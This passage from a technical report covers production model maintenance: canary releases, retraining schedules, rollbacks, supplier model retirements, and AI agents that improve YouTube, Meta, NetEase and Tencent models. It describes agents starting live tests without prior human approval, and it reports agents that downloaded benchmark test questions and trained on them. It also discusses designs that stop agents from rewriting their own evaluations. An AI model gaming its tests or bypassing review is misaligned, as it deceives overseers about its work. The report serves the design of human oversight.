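and must be at least 1. With 60 wins and 40 losses, z is 2 and the candidate passes. With 52 wins and 48 losses, z is 0.4 and the old model stays. This is a lenient test, since a candidate no better than the baseline would pass about 16% of the time.

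Small canaries catch only large faults. Uber calculated that, for a measure that averages about 0.8, it needed at least 18,000 users across both versions to be 90% confident that a release had not caused a regression of more than 3%. The software engineer Brooker (2022) points out that releasing in stages doesn't make faults less likely and helps only if enough time passes between stages for them to show. Faults in fraud detection may take weeks to show, so a canary that lasts an hour can show whether the software runs and how many payments it blocks, but not whether it blocks the right ones.

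Canary stages also delay updates. In the example from Sadeghian and colleagues, they add 3,700 cases to the 2,690 needed before retraining, so the update is not complete until about 6,390 cases after the drift begins. When the tests weighted a retraining no more heavily than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. This may not hold for a bank, because the tests counted every error equally. A canary is most useful when a bad release could do exceptional damage, for instance by blocking every payment at once.

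Meta's advertising system runs thousands of experiments at once. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) describes an offline validator that blocks faulty models, a risk score for experiments, a gradual release with health checks, and a "big red button" for emergencies. A bank could use a similar risk score to decide which releases wait for human review.

Before the full release, software typically checks that the guardrail metrics have held at every stage, and a manager may make the final decision. Faults can still appear during the full release if the canary missed an important group of customers or the full traffic overloads the servers. The old version therefore has to stay ready in case the release must be rolled back.

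### How often to update

Every run costs computing time and staff time, and every week without one leaves an older model in use. A simple model shows how the two costs balance. Suppose that *t* weeks after an update, staleness costs the bank *ct* dollars a week. Over an interval of T weeks this adds up to cT²/2. If each update costs K, the average weekly cost is

K/T + cT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2K/c). At that interval, the accumulated cost of staleness is exactly equal to the cost of an update.

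Suppose c is $400. If people prepare the data, run the tests and approve the release, an update might cost $45,000, and the best interval between updates is 15 weeks. If automation cuts the cost of an update to $1,250, the best interval falls to 2.5 weeks and the average weekly cost falls from $6,000 to $1,000. The bank then makes six times as many updates, and each one could introduce a fault. If an engineer spends three days watching each release, that work increases from about 10 days a year to 62.

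| Cost of an update | Best interval | Updates a year | Days of watching a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | 15 weeks | 3.5 | 10 |
| $5,000 | 5 weeks | 10.4 | 31 |
| $1,250 | 2.5 weeks | 20.8 | 62 |

The middle row includes the cost of monitoring. If three days of an engineer's time cost $3,750, an automated update costs $5,000 in total, and the best interval is five weeks. If nobody monitors the updates, the bank should instead add the expected cost of undetected faults to K. If the bank leaves out both costs, automation makes frequent updates look cheapest.

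The result isn't very sensitive to errors in the estimates. If K is four times what the bank thought, it will update twice as often as it should, which raises its average cost by only 25%. A bigger weakness is the assumption that staleness grows steadily. A new kind of fraud can make a model stale overnight. At the other extreme, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that retraining monthly instead of weekly on weekly sales data cut costs by almost 75% without making forecasts less accurate, so c was close to zero for at least a month.

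Cash App, a US payments service, has published a method that forecasts staleness from a model's own history. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the cost of a schedule as

cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If a company makes 10,000 predictions a week, loses $9 on each error and pays $45,000 to retrain, α is 0.5. Retraining then breaks even if it lowers the error rate by five percentage points for ten weeks.

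The method forecasts how accurate the current model and its possible replacements will be. It does this by fitting a simple regression to records of past models, using the training date, the testing date, the gap between them and a summary of drift. It then estimates a range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the current model. It retrains if retraining has the lower total cost at the 95th percentile, a nearly worst case, and it updates its forecasts as new results arrive.

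Regol and colleagues tested the method on five real and two synthetic datasets, over a range of values of α. It had the lowest cost on every dataset except one on flight delays, where an earlier cost-aware method called CARA did slightly better. Some margins were tiny (0.1293 against 0.1294 on a dataset of reviews), but on wildlife photographs the method's cost was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the best alternative.

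On a dataset of Australian electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight never retrained when retraining was expensive, and the method retrained 0.1 times on average. A common drift detector retrained about once whatever the cost, because its rule doesn't include cost. When retraining was cheap, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy, while the method retrained 2.5 times and reached 75%. The method still had the lowest cost of the practical methods, but it missed much of the possible gain because it retrained too rarely.

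According to Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, the method requires a rough estimate of α and some records of past performance. A team without such records can use a simpler rule from *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026). If an unnecessary retraining costs $1,000 and waiting with a stale model costs $4,000, the team should retrain once the probability that the model is stale exceeds 1,000/(1,000 + 4,000), or 20%. Neither rule helps much if nobody can agree on the costs. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that the question of when to retrain loses its meaning for systems that update almost continuously, as some advertising and trading models do.

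### What a rollback cannot undo

Uber automatically rolls software back to the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use cross a limit. These signals appear within minutes, but evidence that a model is letting more fraud through may take weeks to appear. By then, rolling back can be harder than switching to an old model file.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration along with the model, including the input definitions and search indexes that the model uses. For example, if the new version measures account age in days and the old one in months, restoring only the old model will give it numbers about thirty times too large.

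Stored data can also prevent a rollback. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses the data it saves, which the old version can't read. Amazon splits such a change into two releases. The first makes every server able to read both formats while still writing the old one. The second, usually after a few days, lets the servers write the new format. Engineers also rehearse the rollback in a test environment by installing the new version on half the servers, then on all of them, and then removing it.

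Rolling back a model does not undo what the system has already done. If a faulty fraud model has blocked 5,000 honest payments, the bank still has to find the customers, release their money and perhaps compensate them. Staff can identify which customers to contact by using a change record that links each decision to a model version.

The faulty model may also have altered the data used to train later models. If it blocked every payment to a new online shop, for example, the bank may not find out which of them were legitimate. If the pipeline labels these payments as fraud, the next model will learn to associate the shop with fraud. If it leaves them out, the next model will have little data on the shop. The bank can exclude the faulty model's labels and have people investigate some of the blocked payments. It can also let through a small random sample of low-value suspicious payments to see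 which are fraudulent, though this will allow some fraud.

Recommendation systems create similar loops. If a video platform shows one video to 9,000 people and another to 1,000, and a tenth of each group clicks, the videos get 900 and 100 clicks. A model trained on the totals would rank the first far above the second, although viewers liked them equally. Restoring an earlier model does not remove these clicks from the training data.

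After a rollback, a pipeline may immediately retrain on the data that caused the problem. Sadeghian and colleagues prevent this with a waiting period that depends on the cause of the rollback. If the data was corrupted, the pipeline cannot retrain until 200 consecutive cases have looked clean or a long time limit has passed. If the candidate model simply performed badly, the wait is shorter, and a severe fall in accuracy can end it early.

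### When a supplier changes the model

The bank's chatbot may run on a language model that another company hosts. That company decides when to update or retire the model, so the chatbot can change even when the bank hasn't run its own pipeline. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions that a customer can ask the supplier beforehand, such as how much notice it gives, whether the old and new versions are available at the same time, and whether it repeats its safety evaluation after an update.

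The usual protection is to fix the version, so that the bank's software requests a specific model, often identified by date, rather than whichever is current. The options vary by supplier. Microsoft lets customers of its cloud service upgrade as soon as a new default version appears, wait until the current one expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. It gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default for OpenAI's models. Automatic upgrades can bring a new model to the bank's customers without it passing any of the bank's gates, but if the bank refuses them, the chatbot stops working when the old model retires unless somebody has switched it to another.

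Customers who stay on a fixed model version still have to change when the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and sometimes only two weeks for a preview, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a developer on the OpenAI community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Versions that customers have trained further on their own data retire with the original model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 have failed since Anthropic retired it on November 30, 2026.

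Providers sometimes withdraw models without notice. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and took both offline the same day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Both were active again by December, but a company that depended on them needed another model in the meantime. The bank should therefore keep a substitute model that has already passed its tests, or be able to transfer customers to staff.

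Before accepting a new version, the bank can run regression tests, a fixed set of cases that check whether what used to work still does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running them after a change of model, instructions or search ranking, or a major update to the documents the system consults. Because the system's wording varies, the tests should check for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a leaked account number, rather than require identical text.

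An average score isn't enough to judge a new model, because it can hide questions on which the model got worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of the questions had a statistically significant fall in success rate of at least 20 percentage points. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the average on the same test fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A customer reading the answers might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

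The tests need repeating because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model gets each of 200 questions right 90% of the time, about 18 answers will go from right to wrong between one run and the next, even if nothing has changed. This variation also makes it hard to prove that a supplier has silently updated a model. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The supplier may have changed something, or the failure may have been chance.

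Tests should include requirements missing from the instructions. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that large regressions were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After one small update to GPT-4o, its answers were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. There is also no reliable shortcut for choosing which answers to check. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the best warning sign, such as the new model's confidence, depended on the task and the update.

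If the new version fails and the old one is still available, the bank can switch back, but it should test that change too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, found that returning to the older model after a successful upgrade could cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade had. By the time the bank switches back, it may have adjusted its instructions and software to the new model, so the old one may no longer work well with them.

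## AI agents that improve production models

Besides retraining the bank's fraud model, an agent that maintains it might add an input such as the number of new payees in the past hour, replace part of the architecture, or make missed frauds count for more during training. After testing a change, the agent records the result and can consult it before its next attempt.

Wang and colleagues, who built YouTube's system, describe this as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Let Φ be the model's configuration. It includes the architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model during training) and the reward (the definition of a good outcome that the model learns from). Training finds the weights θ with the lowest loss L, or prediction error, on the data D:

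θ*(Φ) = argmin L(D; θ, Φ)

The outer problem is to find the configuration whose trained model does best on M, the results the company really wants:

Φ* = argmax M(θ*(Φ)), within limits such as training cost

A retraining pipeline solves only the first problem, and does so again each time D changes. The second takes much longer because YouTube wants long-term user satisfaction, and evidence of that takes days or weeks of live use to collect. Software has been able to search for configurations for years, but only among options that engineers listed in advance, such as certain learning rates or layer types. A language model can write a layer that isn't on the list and draw on records of earlier experiments.

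Those records improved the agent's results considerably. Wang and colleagues compared versions of their agent over six runs of 70 ideas each. On a standardised loss where lower is better, the agent averaged −0.84 with the full history, sorted from best to worst, and 1.05 with no history. A weaker language model with the full history averaged 0.85, so removing the history worsened the loss about as much as using the weaker model. Wang and colleagues also call it critical to tell the agent that it is an expert engineer, but their evidence for this is weak. Without that instruction the average was −0.52, and the two intervals overlap heavily.

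### Live experiments without prior approval

YouTube's system can test a change on users before any person has approved it. Two agents share the work. In the main deployment, both use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they read and add to a shared history called the Experiment Journal.

The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score finished candidates. It has separate roles for the optimiser, the architecture and the reward, because an agent given the whole codebase at once began to make things up. A typical change is about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand. The agent submits only the changed lines, because when it had to write out the whole file, it often left out settings that should have stayed the same.

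One architectural change replaced a plain sequence of layers with two parallel branches whose outputs are multiplied. One branch carries the information, and the other acts as a gate, producing values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the information passes through. Changes like this are easy to compare because the loss measures the same thing before and after.

A new reward, however, changes what the loss measures. A model trained to predict only clicks will have a lower loss than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. The agent therefore scores rewards on a separate measure, such as how closely the model's predictions match the videos that people later watched for a long time. It queried user logs and arrived at a reward that multiplies the old one by a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with the site.

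The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates in the journal, using live results where they exist, then trains the best ones and gives them a share of real traffic. It ends the experiments that drop out of the top group and writes the results of the others into the journal. People give the offline agent an initial research idea and, at the end, review the metrics the online agent collected. Candidates therefore reach users automatically, and people review them only afterwards. The limits on guardrail metrics shown in the paper, such as a maximum rise of 1% for one metric, are part of the agent's written instructions. Language models don't always follow instructions, so a company that copied this design should also enforce the limits in ordinary software.

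Wang and colleagues put the agents' output at around 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 by hand. These are orders of magnitude rather than exact counts, and they don't separate live experiments from those that ended after training. Calls to the language models cost about $20,000 over six months. The paper lists nine changes with their measured effects, seven on the page where people watch videos and two on another part of YouTube (95% intervals in brackets):

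| Change | Effect across YouTube | Effect on that part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% [0.03, 0.09] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
| Training four times faster | −0.01% [−0.05, 0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, 0.13] |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% [−0.03, 0.05] | +0.09% [0.04, 0.15] |
| Gated architecture | +0.06% [0.02, 0.11] | +0.14% [0.08, 0.21] |
| Refined gates | −0.02% [−0.05, 0.01] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
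| New reward | +0.05% [0.02, 0.08] | +0.17% [0.13, 0.22] |
| Tuned reward settings | +0.05% [0.01, 0.08] | +0.21% [0.13, 0.29] |
| Second site: new optimiser | +0.03% [0.01, 0.05] | +0.16% [0.06, 0.26] |
| Second site: new architecture | +0.08% [0.04, 0.13] | +1.10% [0.98, 1.22] |

Three of the nine effects across YouTube could be zero. Two of these come from changes that made training faster, where an effect near zero is good enough. The paper doesn't name the metrics, which is a bigger problem for outsiders because they can't tell what users did more of.

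The gains are small, but human engineers also make small gains on a mature system. On the YouTube-wide metric, the agents' improvements beat, on average, 64% of the launches that engineers had made by hand over six months. On the local metric, they beat 73%. Engineers had also spent several months looking for reward settings that improved both metrics. In two weeks, the agent found settings that improved both by adjusting four of them.

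### Approving a plan and a budget

In March 2026, Meta described its Ranking Engineer Agent, which works on the models that choose advertisements. Before a run, the agent draws up a plan and estimates how much computing it will need, and an engineer approves the approach. The agent then tests ideas separately, combines the promising ones and uses the rest of the computing budget on the best combinations. Because training takes hours or days, the agent shuts down after starting a job and resumes when the job finishes. A run can last for weeks, and engineers check on it periodically.

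The agent handles routine failures without telling engineers. If a job runs out of memory or its training becomes unstable, the agent consults a list of known problems and can drop the job and carry on. It pauses or stops when it reaches the spending limit, and it can work only on the code for ranking advertisements. Engineers approve the budget and scope before they have seen any of the resulting models, so Meta also requires people to give the final approvals.

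According to Meta, three engineers using the agent produced launch proposals for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model, or 16 in total. Meta doesn't say how many of the proposals went live. It also reports that the agent "doubled average model accuracy" across six models but doesn't define accuracy. A literal doubling is hard to believe for advertising models that engineers have been improving for years. Meta may mean that the improvement over the baseline doubled.

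*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with more frequent approvals, built by many of the same engineers. An engineer reviews the agent's ideas, then the planned experiments and their computing budget, then the results and finally the written proposal. At each point the engineer can ask for changes or end the run. This limits how far a mistake can spread. For example, if the agent's code calls a function that doesn't exist, a check can catch it before training starts.

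The published gains come only from offline tests. On one experimental model, one attempt at enlarging the architecture reduced prediction error by 0.44%, and several rounds of architectural changes reduced it by 0.58%. Adding ideas for more efficient training brought the reduction to 2.56%. The agent did best when it applied a technique that had already worked on a similar model. This ability is useful for a company with dozens of models, most of which its senior engineers rarely have time to improve.

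Much of the agent's ability came from tools and instructions specific to Meta. The full system answered 68% of basic questions about a model's training setup correctly, compared with 16% for a general machine-learning agent and 8% for a language model without such tools. Gao and colleagues also changed only the language model. When the instructions put the agent under competitive pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 found the largest improvement of any combination of model and instructions, whereas GPT-5 became more cautious and lost most of the gains it had made under ordinary instructions. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that a supplier's update can change how an agent does maintenance, so a team should retest its agent after such an update.

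### Steering a run without pausing it

The model in *MLE Agents* chooses which searches to suggest when somebody taps Meta's search bar, before they type anything. Engineers gave the agents a single number to reduce:

objective = 0.3 × (error in predicting clicks) + 0.7 × (error in predicting later engagement)

Later engagement has the larger weight because improvements in predicting it had matched live results more closely in past experiments. Software accepts a candidate if its objective is at least 0.0005 lower than that of a control run trained at the same time. A candidate that only reduces the error on clicks by 0.001 lowers the objective by 0.0003 and is rejected. The same reduction in the error on later engagement lowers the objective by 0.0007, so that candidate is accepted. The engineers chose the weights and the threshold in advance, and those choices determined more than a thousand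 such decisions.

Each round starts with a call to Claude Opus 4.8 that gathers ideas from Meta's code and the research literature. A second call picks seven ideas, and seven more calls write the code for them in parallel. In 131 rounds over 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 candidates and accepted 325. The objective fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388. An engineer then reviewed the accumulated changes, and people ran a live test of the resulting model. The number of searches rose by 0.23% (95% interval 0.08% to 0.38%), but the page took longer to appear.

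The 325 acceptances were decisions about what to try next, and users saw only the final model. The person who approved it had to judge a month of changes at once. The system makes this more manageable by saving each accepted change separately and logging the idea behind it, the training job, the scores and the decision. If the final model has a fault, an engineer can replay the changes to find the one that caused it.

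During the run, engineers steered the agents by editing files that the agents read at the start of each round. They could add an idea, list a direction that had failed or tighten a limit on training. An earlier version made eight unsuccessful changes to the optimiser before an engineer pointed it towards the architecture. Engineers also replaced that version's objective, which had rewarded it for predicting obvious clicks. Each intervention took effect in the next round, so none stopped the run.

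The human here is on the loop, in the sense used earlier. A correction can arrive too late for the current round, whose jobs typically take about three and a half hours, but the unfinished work does not reach users. The delay mainly wastes computing time, which is not trivial. The whole campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $720,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

### Fixed software between the agent and the code

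*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how NetEase improves the recommendations in DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. Language-model agents suggest changes and write code, but ordinary software with fixed rules runs the training, reads the scores, checks the guardrail metrics and updates the working version. The software requires evidence it can check, such as a saved model or a recorded score, before it advances a candidate, so an agent's claim that the candidate works is not enough.

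Several agents with different specialisms first propose ideas independently, and others then look for flaws in them. To help decide which ideas deserve a training run, the software estimates how often each general direction succeeds:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

An untried direction gets an estimated success rate of 1/2, while one with 3 successes in 20 attempts gets 4/22, or about 18%. This gives new directions a fair chance. The software combines this estimate with others, such as risk and expected improvement. The agent that writes the code may edit only the parts named in the proposal. It can't change the code that trains and evaluates candidates, so it can't raise its score by rewriting the test.

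After the evaluation, the software discards any candidate that fails on a guardrail metric. It adds the remaining candidates with a large enough gain to the working version, which later experiments build on. It stores those with a smaller gain and discards the others. NetEase's logs contain 1,586 completed evaluations over several months. Based on the percentages in the paper, this works out to about 70 candidates added to the working version and about 160 stored. The share added, about 4%, is far below the 30% that Meta's search agents accepted, but this is little evidence of which agents are better because the two companies set different thresholds.

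Engineers choose which candidates enter a live test, and human reviewers decide on the full release. This process led to nine releases. Time spent on content rose by 1.01% to 1.73% in eight of them, and the share of users who viewed content rose by 0.34% to 2.06% in six. Zhang and colleagues also add up the gains, to 10.83% for time spent, but warn against reading such sums as a combined effect. They report no confidence intervals, and the releases involved two feeds.

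NetEase's records don't reliably link each released version to the offline experiment that produced it. After a failure, an engineer might know which version caused it but be unable to find the agent's original reasoning or test results.

### Which decisions people keep

All these systems leave the starting direction and the last review before full release to people. They differ in what happens between the two:

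| System | Before the run | During the run | Live test | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | People supply the initial idea | Agents choose, train and score candidates | Agent starts and ends it | People review the live results |
| Meta advertising, Ranking Engineer Agent | Engineer approves the plan and budget | Agent works within the budget; engineers check periodically | Not described | People give final approval |
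| Meta advertising, A-MLE | Engineer approves the ideas, experiments and budget | Agent runs experiments; engineer confirms the results | Not described | People review the agent's proposal |
| Meta search | Engineers set the objective | Agents choose candidates; engineers can redirect them | People run it | People decide |
| NetEase | Engineers set goals, guardrail metrics and editable code | Agents propose; fixed software decides what to keep | Engineers choose the candidates | Human review decides |

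The most important difference is who can start a live test, because mistakes in a live test affect real people. If YouTube tests a bad candidate, some users get worse recommendations for a while. If the bank tests one, it may lose money to fraud or block somebody's rent payment. Letting an agent start live tests is therefore easier to justify for videos than for payments, though the bank could still let an agent start shadow tests.

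A system at Tencent suggests what is lost when no person approves an agent's changes. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses problems with a recommendation pipeline and drafts corrections, which an operator decides whether to apply. Ao and colleagues kept this approval step for two reasons. Some of the agent's diagnoses made sense on the evidence it had but broke business rules it couldn't see. Operators also made decisions for reasons that nobody had written down, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. The evidence is limited because the approval procedure had so far been piloted for only eight days, with 16 runs.

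The second reason is partly fixable. The bank could give its agent a calendar of planned campaigns and periods when nobody may change the fraud model. But somebody has to keep it up to date, and an agent can't detect what is missing from it. Agents can, however, detect things that operators miss. At Tencent, the platform revealed an item whose actual ranking weight was 67 times lower than the value shown to operators in the settings.

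### How often agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents do the work of its own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August 1 to October 18, 2026, the agents succeeded without human intervention in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise may have come from researchers choosing different tasks for the agents.

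Maintenance needs both kinds of work. An agent that succeeds 79% of the time would be a useful addition to a bank's existing alarms but risky as the only monitor. The lower figure is for the code between a model and its users, where a fault can take down a service even if the model is good. The recommendation systems may do well partly because their agents do little of this work. YouTube's agents make short edits to a model definition, and at NetEase, fixed software runs the jobs.

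A success rate also does not show what happens in the remaining cases. An agent that stops and asks for help counts as needing intervention, and so does one that damages a running service until somebody steps in. The rate can also change with the definition of success. Tencent's platform ran 1,624 commands in 78 days, and 78.6% succeeded if a command that was still waiting counts as a failure, or about 84% if waiting counts as correct behaviour. For maintenance, the bank would want to know how many failures the agent reported itself, how many were caught by other checks and how many reached customers.

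The evidence for all these systems comes from the companies that built them, which have an interest in showing that their agents work. Companies also rarely publish failed deployments, so the typical attempt is probably less successful than these. The reports from YouTube, Meta and NetEase omit the number of candidates that did worse than the baseline in live tests, so we can't tell how often an agent's changes gave users worse results.

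## How an automated loop can record progress that is not real

If engineers train the same model twice on the same data, the two copies usually get slightly different scores, because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order. A changed model can therefore score higher than the original without being any better. This will rarely mislead a team that tests five changes a year. An agent that tests a thousand will get many lucky results, and if it builds on them, its records will show steady progress whether or not the model has improved.

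### The KEEP ratchet

Zhang and colleagues identified this risk in AutoLR, NetEase's system, and call it the KEEP ratchet. KEEP is the software's label for a candidate that it adds to the working version. For each candidate, the software combines offline measures of clicks and watch time into a score s and calculates the gain:

Δ = s(working version with the change) − s(working version)

If the guardrail metrics hold, the software marks a candidate KEEP when Δ is at least a fixed threshold, τ_keep. It stores candidates that fall slightly short and discards the rest.

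The loop decides whether to keep each change based on a single training run. If luck lifts the measured gain Δ above the threshold τ_keep, a useless change enters the working version, and the agents build and test every later candidate on top of it. This is worse than a failed experiment, which wastes only computing time.

The software has an option that would help by raising the threshold to a multiple of σ, the measured variation between repeated runs, whenever that multiple is higher than τ_keep. This option was off in the configuration that Zhang and colleagues audited. NetEase also had no noise measurements that matched the version in use, so the software used the fixed threshold.

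The audit shows that changes that scored well by luck could build up, but not how many did or how much damage they caused. Only 480 of 1,583 scored evaluations have a record of the threshold that applied, so Zhang and colleagues replayed them all with a threshold of 0.001. The middle half of the gains spanned about 0.0012 on one feed and 0.0013 on the other, so the threshold was about as large as the ordinary difference between candidates. But this spread mixes noise with real differences in quality, and the archive has too few repeated runs of the same version to separate them. Guardrail results survive for only part of one feed. Because engineers still choose which candidates go into live tests, the most likely harm is a misdirected search rather than a bad release.

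### How much false progress luck can produce

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes that have no effect. The software remeasures the working version for each test, and the noise in each measured gain follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the threshold for accepting a change is σ, each useless change has a 15.9% chance of passing, so about 159 pass. Their measured gains average 1.53σ and add up to about 242σ, even though the model's actual performance hasn't changed.

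If each change must pass a second, independent test, the chance falls to 0.159 × 0.159, or 2.5%, and only about 25 get through.

Slightly harmful changes can pass too. If each of the 1,000 changes made the model worse by half of σ, about 67 would still pass a single test. The loop would record a total gain of 96σ while the model had become 33σ worse, assuming the effects add up.

These figures are not an estimate for NetEase, where only 4.7% of gains on one feed and 8.5% on the other reached 0.001. Both shares are well below 15.9%, perhaps because many of the changes did some harm or because the noise was smaller than the threshold.

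False gains accumulate more slowly if the software compares new candidates with the working version's recorded score, because each lucky pass raises the score the next candidate must beat. But the software may then reject a real improvement for falling short of a lucky score that the working version itself could not repeat.

Experiments with self-improving agents show that this happens in practice. When *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) re-evaluated the results of such loops, most of the recorded gain disappeared. The errors also compounded, and by the final round the results of repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the method and the model. Some recorded improvements are clearly luck. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the improvements found by autoresearch, an agent loop built by the AI researcher Andrej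 Karpathy, included changes to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

Meta's search agents had better protection than NetEase's, because each round included a control run. However, *MLE Agents* reports that the engineers set the threshold for accepting a change, 0.0005, at the average difference between past repeat runs. If the noise is normally distributed and "average" refers to the size of the difference, that is only about 0.8 standard deviations, and 21% of changes with no effect would pass. The agents accepted 30% of their candidates. The seven candidates in a round also shared one control, so a control run that happened to do badly would have made all seven look better than they were.

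If the 325 accepted gains had all been real and had added up, the objective would have fallen by at least 0.16, but it fell by only 0.022. Noise could explain the gap, but changes may also overlap, and some accepted changes were left out of the final model. Some of the changes that stayed in made the objective worse, and the agent removed one harmful change only after 18 later experiments had exposed it. The final model did better overall in the live test, though many of its parts could still be useless.

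### Repeat runs and noise controls

Repeating a test makes it easier to tell real improvement from noise. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), an unchanged robot agent completed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks in three attempts. Although the totals were nearly identical, 20 of the tasks had different outcomes in different attempts. On a set of 33 tasks, the smallest improvement that one run could reliably detect was about 25 percentage points, compared with 14 for three runs. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

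An agent can save computing time by rerunning only the candidates that pass. In Meta's campaign, rerunning all 325 of them once would have increased the number of completed runs by about a quarter, not counting extra controls.

Requiring a change to pass twice also rejects some real improvements. In the hypothetical example, a change with a true gain of 2σ has an 84% chance of passing one test and a 71% chance of passing two. For a true gain of σ, the chance falls from 50% to 25%. Most of the gains left in a mature system are small, so a very strict rule may stop progress altogether.

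*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) measured this cost by comparing eight acceptance rules over 30 simulated or repeated campaigns each.

A rule modelled on the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, ended with an average improvement of 2.35 percentage points. Taking the candidate with the best measured score gave 7.04, and the paper's own method gave 7.02. In three of the campaigns, the best-score rule accepted 35 changes, six of them false, while the paper's method accepted ten, none false. So false acceptances did not necessarily hurt the final result, but they did leave more changes to review and maintain.

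A second run helps only if the candidate has to clear a meaningful threshold. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a rule that accepts a gain above 2σ at once and accepts any smaller gain if a second run also beats the current version. If the current version's score is known exactly, a useless change has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2σ and a 47.7% chance of a smaller gain, which the second run confirms half the time. The rule would therefore accept about 26% of useless changes, more than the single test at σ. It accepts fewer if the current version's score was inflated by luck.

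*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) recommends checking for errors already in the working version by removing each edit in turn to see whether the result depends on it. This lets a team undo some of the edits the loop has kept, although with hundreds of edits the team would probably have to test them in groups.

### Untouched test data

Repeating the training doesn't remove luck in the test data. If the bank's agent scores a thousand candidates on the same 10,000 payments, some will happen to suit those payments, and they will probably do well on them again after retraining. The second pass in the example above is independent only if it also uses new data.

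*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents entered machine-learning competitions. Choosing each agent's final entry by its score on the hidden test data, instead of its score on the data the agent had used during its search, raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gain probably overstates the harm from reusing data, because choosing by the hidden score also favours entries that scored well there by chance.

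Reusing evaluation data does less harm when the agent has few options. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found little overfitting when software searched a limited set of models and settings, and scores on the reused data and on separate test data improved together. An agent that writes its own code has many more ways to raise its score without real improvement, including cheating. *ImportAI 449* describes agents that downloaded a benchmark's test questions and trained on them.

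The agent must have no access to the final test data. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the agents worked on 151 recordings, and the experimenters scored the finished program on another 107. They also removed the expected answers from the error reports sent to the agents, because an earlier version had leaked them. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) similarly recommends separating an easily computed score that guides the search from a protected one used to certify the result.

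Test data are no longer untouched once their results influence the next round. Because new payments arrive every day, a bank can test a candidate on payments made after the agent finished writing it, provided the bank waits long enough to learn which were fraudulent.

### A precise measure of the wrong thing

More runs and fresh test data can confirm a gain, but they don't make it useful if the objective is wrong. The first version of Meta's search agents tried to improve a measure of how well the model ranked suggestions that people clicked above those they didn't. The measure gave too much weight to people looking for a particular page, whose clicks are easy to predict. Offline gains did not reliably carry over to live use.

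The engineers replaced this measure with the weighted objective described earlier. The resulting model increased searches but made the page slower to display. Speed was a guardrail metric in the live test but not part of the agents' objective, so the agents had no reason to avoid changes that slowed the page. Meta accepted the delay in exchange for the extra searches. *MLE Agents* does not give the size of the delay, so outsiders can't judge whether the exchange was worthwhile.

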